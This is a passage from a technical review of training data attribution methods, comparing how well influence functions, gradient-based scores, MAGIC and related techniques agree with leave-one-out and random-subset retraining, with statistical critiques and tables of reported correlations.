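The error in the formula can't explain all the results. A standard error that is too small pushes p-values down, yet twelve of the eighteen leave-one-out averages are above 0.5. One possible reason is that the runs with and without an image share seeds. Their losses may then rise and fall together, so a test that ignores the pairing and uses $s_a^2 + s_b^2$ overestimates how much the average effect varies. This would outweigh the wrong divisor only if the losses of paired runs had a correlation above 0.98, or above 0.996 if each run counts only once. The other possibility is that the software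 doesn't follow the printed formula. Nguyen and colleagues link to their code, and anyone who wants to reuse the p-values should check the divisor there first.

A paired test avoids both errors. For each of the ten seeds, it averages the loss over the five checkpoints and subtracts the average with the image from the average without it. If $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the ten differences, the standard error of their mean is $s_d/\sqrt{10}$, and the t-test has nine degrees of freedom.

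Even a correct p-value would be an awkward measure of noise, because any nonzero effect becomes significant with enough seeds. The ratio of the mean effect to its standard deviation doesn't have this problem. Nguyen and colleagues use a similar criterion when they call a pair noisy if the standard deviation of the effect exceeds its mean absolute value. For Gaussian effects, that happens when the mean is less than about 0.73 standard deviations from zero.

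### What correlated with what

The paper gives the correlation coefficients in figures and describes them in words. On the means, none of the four measures correlated with leave-one-out retraining, but they correlated with one another. The additional step correlated positively with the influence function, and Grad-Dot correlated positively with Grad-Cos, but correlations between the two pairs were negative.

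The two groups of scores differ only in sign. Nguyen and colleagues define the additional-step effect as the loss after the step minus the loss before, so it is negative for a helpful image. Their influence function is also negative for a helpful image, while the other scores, including the leave-one-out effect, are positive. A working influence function should therefore correlate negatively with leave-one-out retraining in these figures.

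Grad-Dot and the influence function agreed so closely, apart from the sign, that Nguyen and colleagues call the dot product a valid alternative. The two methods also had almost identical p-values. The inverse Hessian apparently had little effect on the results, which would happen if heavy damping made it close to a multiple of the identity matrix. If so, the experiments effectively tested Grad-Dot twice, and they don't show how well an accurate influence function would agree with retraining.

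Grad-Cos had or tied for the lowest average p-value in seventeen of the eighteen experiments, and its average was often far below that of retraining. Nguyen and colleagues call it overconfident, but stability alone isn't a fault, because even a perfect estimate of the average effect would vary less than the results of single retrainings. The lack of correlation with retraining is better evidence against Grad-Cos.

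The standard deviations agreed much better than the means. Pairs whose leave-one-out effect varied a lot between models tended to have estimates that varied too, except with Grad-Cos. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the methods can help find pairs with a stable relationship.

A less encouraging explanation is that the methods may only be identifying unstable queries. The variance of a leave-one-out effect is $s_a^2 + s_b^2$. For a given query, the second term is the same for every training image, and the first probably changes little when one image out of 150 is missing, so the standard deviation depends mostly on the query. Queries on which the models disagree probably also have gradients that vary from model to model. A method could then predict the spread over all 135,000 pairs without any information about which training images matter. This would also explain why Grad-Cos is the exception,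 since it divides by the length of the query's gradient. Computing the correlation of the standard deviations within each query would show which explanation is right.

It is also unclear which experiment the main correlation figure shows. The caption describes a two-layer network trained on digits with varying initial weights, which fits six experiments. The appendix identifies the figure as the third experiment, with 50 images per class. That makes 150 images, but the full list gives 90 for the third experiment and 150 for the fifth. Their leave-one-out averages are 0.714 and 0.331, respectively, so the choice affects how much noise a reader should assume. The mix-up is less serious because Nguyen and colleagues state that their observations hold in all the experiments. A reader can check which experiment is shown by comparing the main figure with the appendix figures for the two.

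### A local change or too much noise

Nguyen and colleagues explain the missing correlation by the difference between local and global change. Leave-one-out retraining alters the whole of training and may produce a very different model, while an additional training step moves the finished model only slightly. The gradient-based methods describe such small movements, so they agree with the additional step and with each other but not with retraining.

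The agreement with the additional step doesn't favour this explanation much, because that agreement follows almost directly from the algebra when steps are small. The agreement among the methods doesn't favour it much either, because they use the same gradients from the same 50 models and share much of their noise.

Noise in the retraining results could also hide a real relationship. If the effects here were as noisy as those in Karthikeyan and Søgaard's comparisons between single seeds, the attenuation formula implies that even a perfect method would have a correlation of only about 0.56 with a ten-seed average on digits, and about 0.27 on letters. A method with a true correlation of 0.50 would appear to have 0.28 on digits and 0.14 on letters. Karthikeyan and Søgaard used larger training sets of 800 to 1,000 images, so single images probably mattered less, and the noise here may be lower.

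To reduce noise, Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the Spearman correlations using only the pairs with a leave-one-out p-value of at most 0.05. Agreement with retraining rose on both digits and photographs but stayed weak. The methods still agreed strongly with each other.

This result fits both explanations. The correlation should rise if noise had been hiding a relationship, but selecting pairs with large effects also raises a correlation. The weak agreement that remains would support the local-global explanation if the selected pairs had little noise, but with the test as printed, many of them may be noisy. Even a correct test would select about 6,750 of 135,000 pairs by chance if no image had any effect. The selection also used the same training runs as the correlation, which favours pairs whose effects looked large by chance.

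In another slip, the appendix compares the selected pairs with all pairs by citing two other figures that both show digit experiments, although half of the comparison is about photographs.

The finding about noise is better supported than the explanation for the missing correlation. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* cites the study for the claim that retraining noise often hides the effect of removing one example. Karthikeyan and Søgaard had already reached the same conclusion by comparing seeds directly, without a significance test.

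Nguyen and colleagues go further and advise that attribution cannot be used where no low-noise pairs exist. That is too strict for someone who can average over more seeds or wants to know the average effect of training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also treat the outcome of training as a distribution, but they use attribution to choose which training data to discard for vision transformers and to find influential examples for image-generating diffusion models.

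The existing training runs could show how much of the gap from perfect correlation is due to noise. For each query, one can correlate the average effects from five of the seeds with those from the other five. If this correlation is $r_h$, the reliability of the ten-seed average is about $2r_h/(1 + r_h)$, and the square root of that reliability is the highest correlation an attribution method can reach with the average.

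If the halves correlate at 0.05, the reliability is 0.095 and the maximum correlation a method can reach is 0.31, so a low correlation reveals little about the method. If they correlate at 0.80, the maximum is 0.94, and a method with a correlation near zero is estimating something other than the average leave-one-out effect. This check works only for experiments in which the two halves have independent seeds. Here, the same 50 models also supplied both the gradients and half of every leave-one-out effect. The attribution scores should come from separately trained models, as Vary and colleagues recommend.

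## What comparisons have found across models and methods

Nguyen and colleagues' eighteen experiments found no agreement between attribution scores and leave-one-out retraining, but other comparisons report correlations as high as 0.99. Better methods explain part of the difference. The rest comes from easier tests, which use convex models, remove more data, or repeat one fixed training run instead of averaging over many. Correlations from different experiments are therefore hard to compare, but results within one experiment show how much each change to a method improves the correlation.

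### Convex models

Koh and Liang (2017) first tested influence scores on a logistic regression trained on MNIST. They picked one misclassified test image and removed, one at a time, the 500 training images with the largest influence scores in absolute value. The predicted changes in loss matched the actual changes almost exactly. They also tested a convolutional network that had not converged, removing the 100 most influential images and training the network further after each removal. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

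Both tests covered a single query and only the most influential images, and selecting images this way raises the correlation. If scores are Gaussian, a method with a correlation of 0.58 over all training examples would reach 0.86 among the 5% with the largest absolute scores. Agreement for the network could therefore be much weaker on typical images. Selection can't explain the result for logistic regression, because selecting images would not make the predicted changes match the actual changes in size.

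To avoid selecting which images to test, Deng and colleagues removed each of 5,000 MNIST images in turn in the *dattri* benchmark and retrained a logistic regression and a small neural network each time. Influence functions did well on the logistic regression, while TRAK was stronger in most of the benchmark's neural network settings.

The five-number model shows why convex models are easy. Removing one of $n$ numbers moves the mean by $g/(n-1)$, where $g$ is the example's gradient. If $g_q$ is the query's gradient, the loss changes by

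$$\frac{g_q\, g}{n-1} + \frac{g^2}{2(n-1)^2}.$$

The influence function captures the first term, up to a common factor, but misses the second. The ratio of the second term to the first is $g/(2g_q(n-1))$, or $g/(8g_q)$ for five numbers and only about $g/(10{,}000\,g_q)$ for 5,000. With only one minimum, there is no seed noise, so one retraining per removal is enough.

### Networks trained from scratch

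Neural networks have neither advantage, and researchers mostly test attribution methods for them on random subsets of the training data, using the linear datamodeling score (LDS). When Park and colleagues introduced this score in 2023, TRAK used only a handful of trained models to match methods that required thousands.

SOURCE, from 2024, changes how the calculation treats curvature. An influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum, while SOURCE estimates how far training would have moved in the steps it actually took. Suppose the Hessian $H$, the step size $\eta$ and the example's gradient $g$ stay constant for $K$ steps. The recursion from unrolled differentiation then adds up to a parameter shift of

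$$\frac{1}{n}\left(I - (I - \eta H)^K\right)H^{-1}g.$$

In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, this multiplies the gradient by $(1 - (1-\eta\sigma)^K)/\sigma$, ignoring the factor $1/n$. An influence function multiplies it by $1/\sigma$, and Grad-Dot uses the same multiplier in every direction. The table compares the three multipliers for $\eta = 0.1$ and $K = 100$, with Grad-Dot scaled by $\eta K$.

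| Curvature $\sigma$ | Multiplier after 100 steps | Influence function | Grad-Dot, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 1,000 | 10 |

SOURCE divides the training run into several segments and does the same calculation for each. Its estimate is close to the influence function's in directions where the loss curves sharply, because training has had time to settle there, and close to Grad-Dot's in flat directions, where it hasn't. The 2024 SOURCE paper reports that the method predicts retraining results better than earlier methods, with the clearest advantage where influence functions work poorly, such as on models that have not converged.

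Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested whether a more accurate Hessian improves the correlation with retraining. It might not, since the formula's other assumptions fail in neural networks. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For each setting, they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained on each half with 50 seeds, about 5,000 runs. They computed influence functions with the exact Hessian and with four approximations, each simpler than the one before.

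1. **Generalised Gauss-Newton (GGN).** The Hessian is the sum of two parts. One contains the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs. The other contains the curvature of the outputs themselves, multiplied by how strongly the loss still depends on them. The GGN keeps only the first part. The missing part vanishes when the network predicts every training example almost perfectly.
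2. **Block-diagonal GGN.** This sets all the entries that link parameters in different layers to zero, so each layer's block can be inverted separately.
3. **EK-FAC.** This approximates the main directions of each block from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then measures the curvature along each direction from the data.
4. **K-FAC.** This uses the same directions but calculates the curvature along each one by multiplying two numbers from the small tables, as if inputs and gradients were independent.

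A layer with 16 inputs, 16 outputs and a bias for each output has 272 parameters, so its block has 272 × 272 = 73,984 entries, while the two tables together have only 545.

The LDS generally fell with each simplification. The next table shows each step's share of the total fall from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, for networks with 16-unit layers.

| Network and training | Hessian to GGN | GGN to block-diagonal | Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | EK-FAC to K-FAC |
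|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 10 epochs | 72% | 13% | -2% | 18% |
| 8 layers, 100 epochs | 19% | 26% | 30% | 24% |
| 8 layers, 1,000 epochs | 5% | 47% | 9% | 39% |
| 4 layers, 100 epochs | 40% | 25% | 12% | 24% |
| 1 layer, 100 epochs | 12% | 9% | 34% | 46% |

The figures are shares of the total fall, not changes in the LDS, although the paper's text describes the 72% as percentage points. The total fall shrank late in training, so 47% of it after 1,000 epochs may be small.

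A small error in the Hessian can greatly reduce the correlation. After 10 epochs, the GGN step accounted for 3.5% of the error in the inverse Hessian but 72% of the fall in the LDS. The part that the GGN omits matters most early in training, when the network still predicts many examples badly. K-FAC's curvature values accounted for most of the error in five of the eight settings, but K-FAC's share of the fall in the LDS was never above 46%. The paper's abstract nonetheless attributes most of the error and most of the lost influence quality to those values.

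Hong and colleagues used no damping and instead ignored every direction with curvature below 0.0001. They did not vary this threshold, and a different one might change the ranking of the methods. The experiment supports using EK-FAC over K-FAC, since the two need the same small tables, but it can't show how large the gain would be in a transformer.

### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning is a favourable case for attribution because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. Vary and colleagues computed EK-FAC influence functions for GPT-2 small fine-tuned on WikiText-2 and averaged the scores of ten models. Compared with models fine-tuned on random halves of the data, with five seeds per half, the averaged scores had an LDS of 0.464. An earlier result for the same setup was 0.468, so the figure appears reproducible. With their noise-to-signal ratio of 0.39, the LDS without seed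 noise would be about $0.464 \times \sqrt{1 + 0.39/5} = 0.48$, so most of the gap from perfect correlation isn't due to seed noise.

In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. For each of four fine-tuning datasets, they trained the model on 100 random subsets and computed the LDS, using the loss from one training run per subset instead of an average over seeds.

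| Method | Average | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.113 | 0.148 | 0.092 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| LESS | 0.162 | 0.164 | 0.096 | 0.130 | 0.256 |
| LoGRA, 1,152 dimensions | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.069 | 0.102 | 0.248 |
| LoGRA, 18,432 dimensions | 0.185 | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.268 |
| TF-IDF | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.249 |
| GTE-Small | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.268 |
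| AirRep | 0.262 | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.461 |

TracIn and the larger version of LoGRA both store 18,432 numbers per example. LoGRA also corrects the gradients for curvature and divides them by their length, and its average correlation is 0.07 higher than TracIn's. Cutting LoGRA's dimensions to a sixteenth lowers the correlation by about 0.05. LESS rescales gradients differently, using the running averages that the AdamW optimizer keeps during training.

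**AirRep**, proposed by Sun and colleagues, scores examples without using gradients. It starts with GTE-Small, a small network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded the losses on separate queries. They then trained GTE-Small to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss on a query. The retraining is therefore done before attribution starts, and one trained AirRep model can score examples from new datasets.

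AirRep also changes how scores combine within a subset. The LDS normally adds up fixed scores for each example. AirRep gives example $i$ the weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{|s_i|}}{\sum_j e^{|s_j|}},$$

where $s_i$ is the example's similarity to the query, and uses $\sum_i \alpha_i s_i$ as the score of the subset. A few very relevant examples therefore count for more than they would in a plain sum. Training the small network raised the average LDS from 0.077 to 0.198, and training it together with the weights raised it further to 0.262. Adding the weights to LoGRA or to the untrained network gained very little.

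AirRep's average lead over LoGRA is 0.078, but about 95% of it comes from Alpaca and SafeRLHF. On Tulu, the two are nearly equal. SafeRLHF contains both safe and unsafe answers. Even TF-IDF, which only compares the words in two texts, scores 0.249 on it, close to LoGRA's 0.268. Random subsets of this dataset may differ mainly in how much text resembles the query, which a method can detect without access to the model. A comparison on such data should include a text-similarity baseline, because a gradient method that only matches the baseline provides no evidence that gradients help.

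The scores here are much lower than the 0.464 for EK-FAC on GPT-2, and seed noise is unlikely to explain the gap. If the noise were the same as on WikiText-2, using one seed instead of five would lower 0.464 only to about 0.41. The two experiments also differ in the model, the data, the size of the subsets and the number of models used to compute the scores, so the gap is weak evidence of how EK-FAC compares with LoGRA.

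### MAGIC and the fixed training run

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the query's final loss with respect to each training example's weight. *Bergson* (2026), a software library that includes MAGIC, describes it as backpropagating through the entire training process. With plain gradient descent on batches of size $B$, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Start at the end of training with the query's gradient, $v_T = \nabla L(q, \theta_T)$.
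2. Go back one step at a time with $v_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)v_{t+1}$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. The vector $v_t$ gives the rate at which the final loss changes with the parameters at step $t$.
3. Estimate the effect of removing example $j$ by adding up the steps that used it:

$$\sum_{t:\, j \in \text{batch}_t} \frac{\eta_t}{B}\, \nabla L(z_j, \theta_t) \cdot v_{t+1}.$$

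TracIn computes nearly the same sum as MAGIC but uses the query's gradient at the checkpoint in place of $v_{t+1}$. It therefore measures whether a step helped the query when it was taken, while MAGIC measures whether that step still helps at the end of training.

The derivative is specific to one training run, so the matching ground truth is retraining with the same seed. This removes seed noise from the comparison, and a perfect method could reach a correlation of 1, but only in predicting how that one run would have gone with different training data.

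Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (*MathaMAGICal*, 2026) tested MAGIC on language models as they learned arithmetic. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic exercises. For the larger model, they took four checkpoints from different stages of learning and trained each for another 100 steps on new data. They scored the blocks of text used in those steps, then repeated the 100 steps 48 times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the blocks.

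The median LDS over eight queries was at least 0.99 for three of the checkpoints and 0.86 for the fourth, from the stage when the model first solved some of the test problems. The fixed run made very small effects measurable. At the last checkpoint, the standard deviation of the loss changes was only 0.000006, still above the numerical precision of about 0.000001.

Grad-Dot failed on the same removals, with an LDS between -0.08 and 0.21 across six windows of training, two of them from the larger model, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC. This result is less favorable to Grad-Dot than Wei and colleagues' finding that it does well at the start of further training. The optimizer may be one reason, since Grad-Dot assumes plain gradient steps, while the main runs here used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) corrects for AdamW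 to remove what it identifies as the dominant source of error in first-order methods that follow the training run. It also finds that the remaining error depends on the learning rate and the length of the run.

MAGIC's high scores did not carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the same blocks was between -0.01 and 0.09. Suppose each score is the sum of an average effect and an independent part that belongs to the run. If two runs correlate at 0.09, a score from either one can correlate with the average effect at no more than $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.30$. Averaging the scores of $E$ runs would raise this limit to

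$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09E}{1 + 0.09(E-1)}},$$

which is 0.71 for 10 runs and 0.91 for 50. If the true correlation between runs is 0.01, even 10 runs reach only 0.30. A fixed-run LDS of 0.99 is thus compatible with a poor prediction of what retraining with a new seed would do.

Broad patterns were more stable than rankings of single blocks. In every run, worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues removed each type of data during eight epochs of training. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when random blocks were removed. Ranking the four synthetic types by the effect of removal gave the same order as ranking them by attribution score, but with only four types, this would happen by chance one time in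 24.

Longer runs also caused problems. Over the full training of the smaller model, the length of $v_t$ grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At that rate, a vector that starts at length 1 exceeds the largest number standard 32-bit arithmetic can store after roughly 18,000 to 22,000 steps, and the run had 30,518 steps. Almost 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the vector's length while carrying it backward through training made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another.

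Each of those two figures is based on 12 subsets. For a single query, a measured correlation of 0.22 with 12 subsets has a 95% interval from about -0.41 to 0.70. The full-run scores are clearly worse than the short-run ones, but the test is too small to show that they contain no information.

The limit depends on more than the number of steps. In one series on the smaller model, extending the run to 400 steps lowered the LDS to -0.08, and reducing the batch from 512 blocks to 64 lowered it to 0.08. Because the total amount of data was fixed, smaller batches also meant more steps, so the experiment can't separate the effects of batch size and step count. Lee and colleagues also tried SOURCE, which needs fewer steps back through training, but it exceeded their 24-hour limit during the first segment.

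### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model collects its own training data by acting in an environment, so removing one record changes the model's behaviour and the data it collects later. *RL-IF* follows the effect of a removed record through later training steps, as unrolled differentiation does, and adds a term for the change in later data. A simpler version, RL-IF-opt, omits this term.

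The FrozenLake test used 256 retraining runs and let the later data change after each removal. Adding the term for later data raised the mean Pearson correlation from 0.46 to 0.69, while TracIn reached 0.54. The standard error for RL-IF-opt is 0.16, so both this gain and the full method's lead over TracIn could be due to chance.

A plausible reason the added term matters in FrozenLake is that the game has a high learning rate and low curvature, so a small change in the data alters the model's behaviour more. By *RL-IF*'s measure, the sampling effect is about 18,000 times as large in FrozenLake as in Ant, a simulated walking robot.

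The paper also tests random subsets on Ant and on HalfCheetah, another simulated robot. The model collects 4,096 records in each of two rounds, and each of the 100 removals takes out half of the total. Each removal has 32 retraining runs, and the whole experiment uses three seeds.

| Method | Ant, Pearson | Ant, Spearman | HalfCheetah, Pearson | HalfCheetah, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.166 | 0.138 |
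| RL-IF-opt | 0.179 | 0.191 | 0.266 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, full | 0.180 | 0.192 | 0.267 | 0.218 |

Following a record's effect through later steps raises the Spearman correlation by about 0.14 on Ant and 0.08 on HalfCheetah. Adding the term for later data raises it by at most 0.001. Even the best correlations are low, although averaging over 32 runs should have removed much of the noise. On HalfCheetah, Pearson exceeds Spearman by 0.049, while the maximum possible difference for jointly Gaussian values is 0.018, so converting one coefficient to the other would be unreliable here.

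### The results side by side

Results can be compared only between rows with the same letter, which use the same model, data and ground truth. This applies even when both rows report an LDS, which is a Spearman correlation.

| Group | Source | Model and data | Method | Removals or subsets | Training runs for each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Koh and Liang | Convolutional network, MNIST | Influence function | 100 single images, the most influential | 1, from the final model | Pearson 0.86 |
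| B | Li and colleagues | GPT-2 small, WikiText-103 | LoRIF | 50 single sequences, random | 50 seeds | Spearman 0.40 |
| B | Li and colleagues | GPT-2 small, WikiText-103 | LoGRA | 50 single sequences, random | 50 seeds | Spearman 0.36 |
| C | *RL-IF* | FrozenLake | TracIn | single records | 256 runs in total | Pearson 0.54 |
| C | *RL-IF* | FrozenLake | RL-IF, full | single records | 256 runs in total | Pearson 0.69 |
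| D | Vary and colleagues | GPT-2 small, WikiText-2 | EK-FAC, ten models | 400 random halves | 5 seeds | LDS 0.46 |
| E | Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, four datasets | TracIn | 100 random subsets | 1 model | LDS 0.11 |
| E | Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, four datasets | LoGRA, 18,432 dimensions | 100 random subsets | 1 model | LDS 0.18 |
| E | Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, four datasets | AirRep | 100 random subsets | 1 model | LDS 0.26 |
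| F | *RL-IF* | Ant | TracIn | 100 random halves | 32 runs | LDS 0.06 |
| F | *RL-IF* | Ant | RL-IF, full | 100 random halves | 32 runs | LDS 0.19 |
| G | Lee and colleagues | 86M and 152M models, six short windows | Grad-Dot | random subsets | the same fixed run | LDS -0.08 to 0.21 |
| G | Lee and colleagues | 86M and 152M models, six short windows | MAGIC | random subsets | the same fixed run | LDS 0.57 to 0.99 |
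| H | Lee and colleagues | 86M model, full training | MAGIC, limited vector length | 12 subsets, for each of two seeds | the same fixed run | LDS 0.17 and 0.22 |

### What agreement depends on

TracIn and Grad-Dot have lower correlations than methods that account for curvature or follow an example's effect through later steps. This holds in every lettered group that includes them, though on FrozenLake the difference could be chance. The gap is about 0.07 to 0.14 in groups E and F, where the ground truth includes ordinary variation between runs or averages over it. It is far larger in group G, where the run is fixed. Fixing the run makes almost everything predictable over a short stretch of training, so a better calculation can improve the prediction more.

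Removing more examples makes the effect easier to distinguish from seed noise but makes the linear approximation worse. In the model that predicts a mean, removing a random half of $n$ examples typically shifts the mean by $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the data, while removing one example shifts it by about $s/n$. With 5,000 examples and a query gradient of size $s$, the curvature term that the influence function misses is about 0.7% of the effect for a random half and 0.01% for a single removal. The approximation error is negligible in this convex model, but it can be large in a neural network, where a large removal can lead training to a different minimum.

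Removing many examples at once also tests whether their effects add up. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) measured how much error comes from assuming that they do. They split the training data for a reasoning task into 24 groups and trained a transformer from scratch on many combinations of groups. The questions required two kinds of fact, and three interchangeable groups supplied each kind. A group could therefore be useless without a group of the other kind, or redundant when another group supplied the same facts.

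In one study, a linear datamodel, which gives each group of training data a fixed score, was fitted directly to 1,024 retraining results. Its normalised squared error on new combinations of groups was 0.669. If the normalisation divides by the variance of the results, the scores explain 33% of that variance, which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.58. Doubling the number of results from 512 to 1,024 lowered the error by only 0.018, so 0.58 is probably close to the limit for any method that adds fixed scores, however accurate its gradients and Hessian. A model that allowed interactions between groups reduced the error to 0.071, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.96 under the same assumption.

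The limit was less severe in a more ordinary setting. For Qwen2-7B fine-tuned on facts about sport and music, a linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance on new subsets, a correlation of at least 0.76. Allowing interactions between examples raised this to 67%, or at least 0.82. A low LDS on data with many duplicates or many interdependent facts may therefore come from assuming that the effects of examples add up, which a better Hessian would not fix.

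GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) is the largest language model in the table that was tested by removing one training example at a time. The 2,550 training runs were feasible because each one only fine-tuned the model on about a thousand sequences. Sun and colleagues' random-subset tests include a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, also during fine-tuning. No leave-one-out comparison is known for a frontier model, and pretraining one again for each removed document would cost far more than any realistic budget allows.

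## Deciding whether an approximation is good enough to use

A Pearson correlation of 0.40 with retraining can come from an excellent method or a mediocre one. When one CIFAR-10 model is trained on each random half of the data, as in the experiments of Vary and colleagues, seed noise limits even a perfect method to 0.475, so 0.40 is a strong result, equivalent to 0.84 without noise. With 20 seeds per half, the limit is 0.92, and 0.40 is equivalent to only 0.43. A user therefore has to rule out other causes before blaming the method for a low correlation, and even after a high one has to check that the method helps with the intended task.

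### Explaining a low correlation

The first check is for noise, because too much of it makes every later check uninformative. The user uses repeated seeds to estimate the highest correlation a perfect method could reach, then compares this cap with the sampling error. With 50 removals and no true relation, correlations vary around zero with a standard error of 0.14, so a cap below about 0.28 makes it hard to tell a perfect method from a useless one. More seeds, larger removals or a smaller training set would help, but a different attribution method would not.

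If the cap is high but the correlation is low, the method may estimate something other than the chosen ground truth. One can check this by comparing it with the quantity it is designed to approximate, such as the effect of one additional training step for Grad-Dot or the PBRF for a damped influence function. If an influence function agrees with the PBRF but not with retraining, the user needs a different method or question. If it agrees with neither, the likely causes are the solver, the damping or a bug.

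For methods that use checkpoints, the target also depends on when they were saved. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) predicts that one example's influence on another can change sign during training and peak sharply when the model moves between stages of learning. The paper confirms this in a toy model and finds matching changes in language models. A sum over checkpoints can therefore have the opposite sign to the effect at the end of training.

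The next two quick checks are for sign errors and pooling. To check the sign, the user scores a training example as its own query. Removing an example almost always raises the loss on that example, so its score should have the sign that marks a helpful example. Software differs on which sign that is. In *Small edits, large models* (2026), which uses the Bergson library to study how advocates' edits to Wikipedia influence a language model, the most negative score marks the most influential document, so sorting the scores from high to low would reverse the ranking. To check pooling, the user computes the correlation within each query. If the correlation is poor only when pooled across queries, the method can still help explain one answer at a time.

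If the correlation is still low after all this, the method is probably poor for this model and dataset. Comparing it with a text-similarity baseline on the same removals then shows whether the gradients add anything beyond text similarity.

### What a high correlation permits

A high correlation can come from very few retrained models. *Small edits, large models* reports a Spearman correlation of 1.00 for MAGIC in each of ten runs, with five training subsets per run, and a p-value below $10^{-23}$. Five subsets have a 1 in 120 chance of falling into the right order by luck, so no single run can support a p-value near that small. All ten runs are unlikely to be perfect by luck, but the test used only 236 training documents.

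Even a well-measured correlation needs translating into practical terms. Suppose someone wants the 1% of training examples with the largest effects and picks the 1% with the highest scores. If effects and scores are jointly Gaussian with correlation $r$, and both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an example with score $x$ has an expected effect of $rx$. The average effect of the chosen examples is therefore $r$ times their average score. For the top fraction $q$ of a Gaussian, that average score is

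$$\frac{\phi(z_q)}{q} = \frac{0.0267}{0.01} = 2.67 \quad \text{for } q = 0.01,$$

where $z_q = 2.33$ is the cutoff and $\phi$ is the Gaussian density. The same assumptions also give the share of the chosen examples that belong to the true top 1%, and the share whose true effect has the wrong sign.

| Correlation | Mean true effect, in standard deviations | In the true top 1% | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
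| 0.2 | 0.53 | 3% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 13% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 2.40 | 54% | almost none |
| 1 | 2.67 | 100% | none |

A correlation of 0.5 is enough to choose a set of examples that matters on average, but not to identify the most important ones, since 87% of the chosen examples fall outside the true top 1%. At a correlation of 0.2, nearly three in ten of the examples predicted to be helpful are harmful.

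This calculation should use the correlation without seed noise, because someone choosing data cares about the average effect. In the CIFAR-10 example, using 0.84 instead of 0.40 raises the expected effect from 1.07 to 2.24.

The calculation can also use a linear datamodeling score (LDS) if the effects of examples add up. Going from single examples to random halves of the $n$ training examples multiplies the covariance of effects and scores, and both variances, by about $n/4$, so the correlation stays the same. For GPT-2 small, the EK-FAC scores of Vary and colleagues have an LDS of about 0.48 without seed noise, which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.50. If single effects were Gaussian, the top 1% of examples by EK-FAC score would have about half the average effect of the true top 1%.

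The effects of single examples usually aren't Gaussian, though, and when they aren't, you can infer much less about the top of the ranking from the correlation. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 examples have an effect of 1 and the rest have none. A perfect choice of ten would have an average effect about 10 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 if the effects were Gaussian. The three sets of estimates below have almost the same correlation.

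| Estimates | Pearson | Right examples in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| True effects plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.17 | 0.50 | usually all ten |
| 1 for five of the ten and for five useless examples, 0 for the rest | 0.49 | five |
| 1 for the ten, 1.73 for ten useless examples, 0 for the rest | 0.49 | none |

A few large errors can fill the top of the ranking with useless examples, even though small errors spread over all the examples barely change it. When a few effects are much larger than the rest, the user has to measure agreement with retraining directly at the top of the ranking.

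### Matching the test to the use

| Use | Figure that matters | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data to remove | Change in loss compared with removing a random set of the same size | Remove the top-ranked set and retrain over several seeds |
| Finding mislabelled examples | Share of the wrong labels in the part of the ranking that someone will inspect | Plant wrong labels and count how many turn up there |
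| Predicting the size of a change | Slope, intercept and squared error | Fit a line on some removals and predict others |
| Finding the source of a fact | Share of the supporting documents near the top | Train on invented facts whose documents are known |
| Explaining one output | Top-$k$ overlap for that query, and its stability across seeds | Remove the top-ranked examples or groups, retrain, and see whether the output changes |

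**Choosing data to remove.** A ranking of single examples can make a poor set, because near-duplicates all get similar scores. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, choose examples one at a time and discount what earlier choices already cover. They treat the network as a Gaussian process, a model that predicts from the covariances between examples, and compute those covariances from the gradients of the network's output. At each step, they pick the example with the highest value of

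$$\frac{v_{x,q}^2}{\sigma^2 + v_x}.$$

Here $v_{x,q}$ is the covariance between the model's outputs on example $x$ and on the query, $v_x$ is the variance of its output on $x$, and $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise. Only $v_{x,q}$ and $v_x$ take the earlier choices into account.

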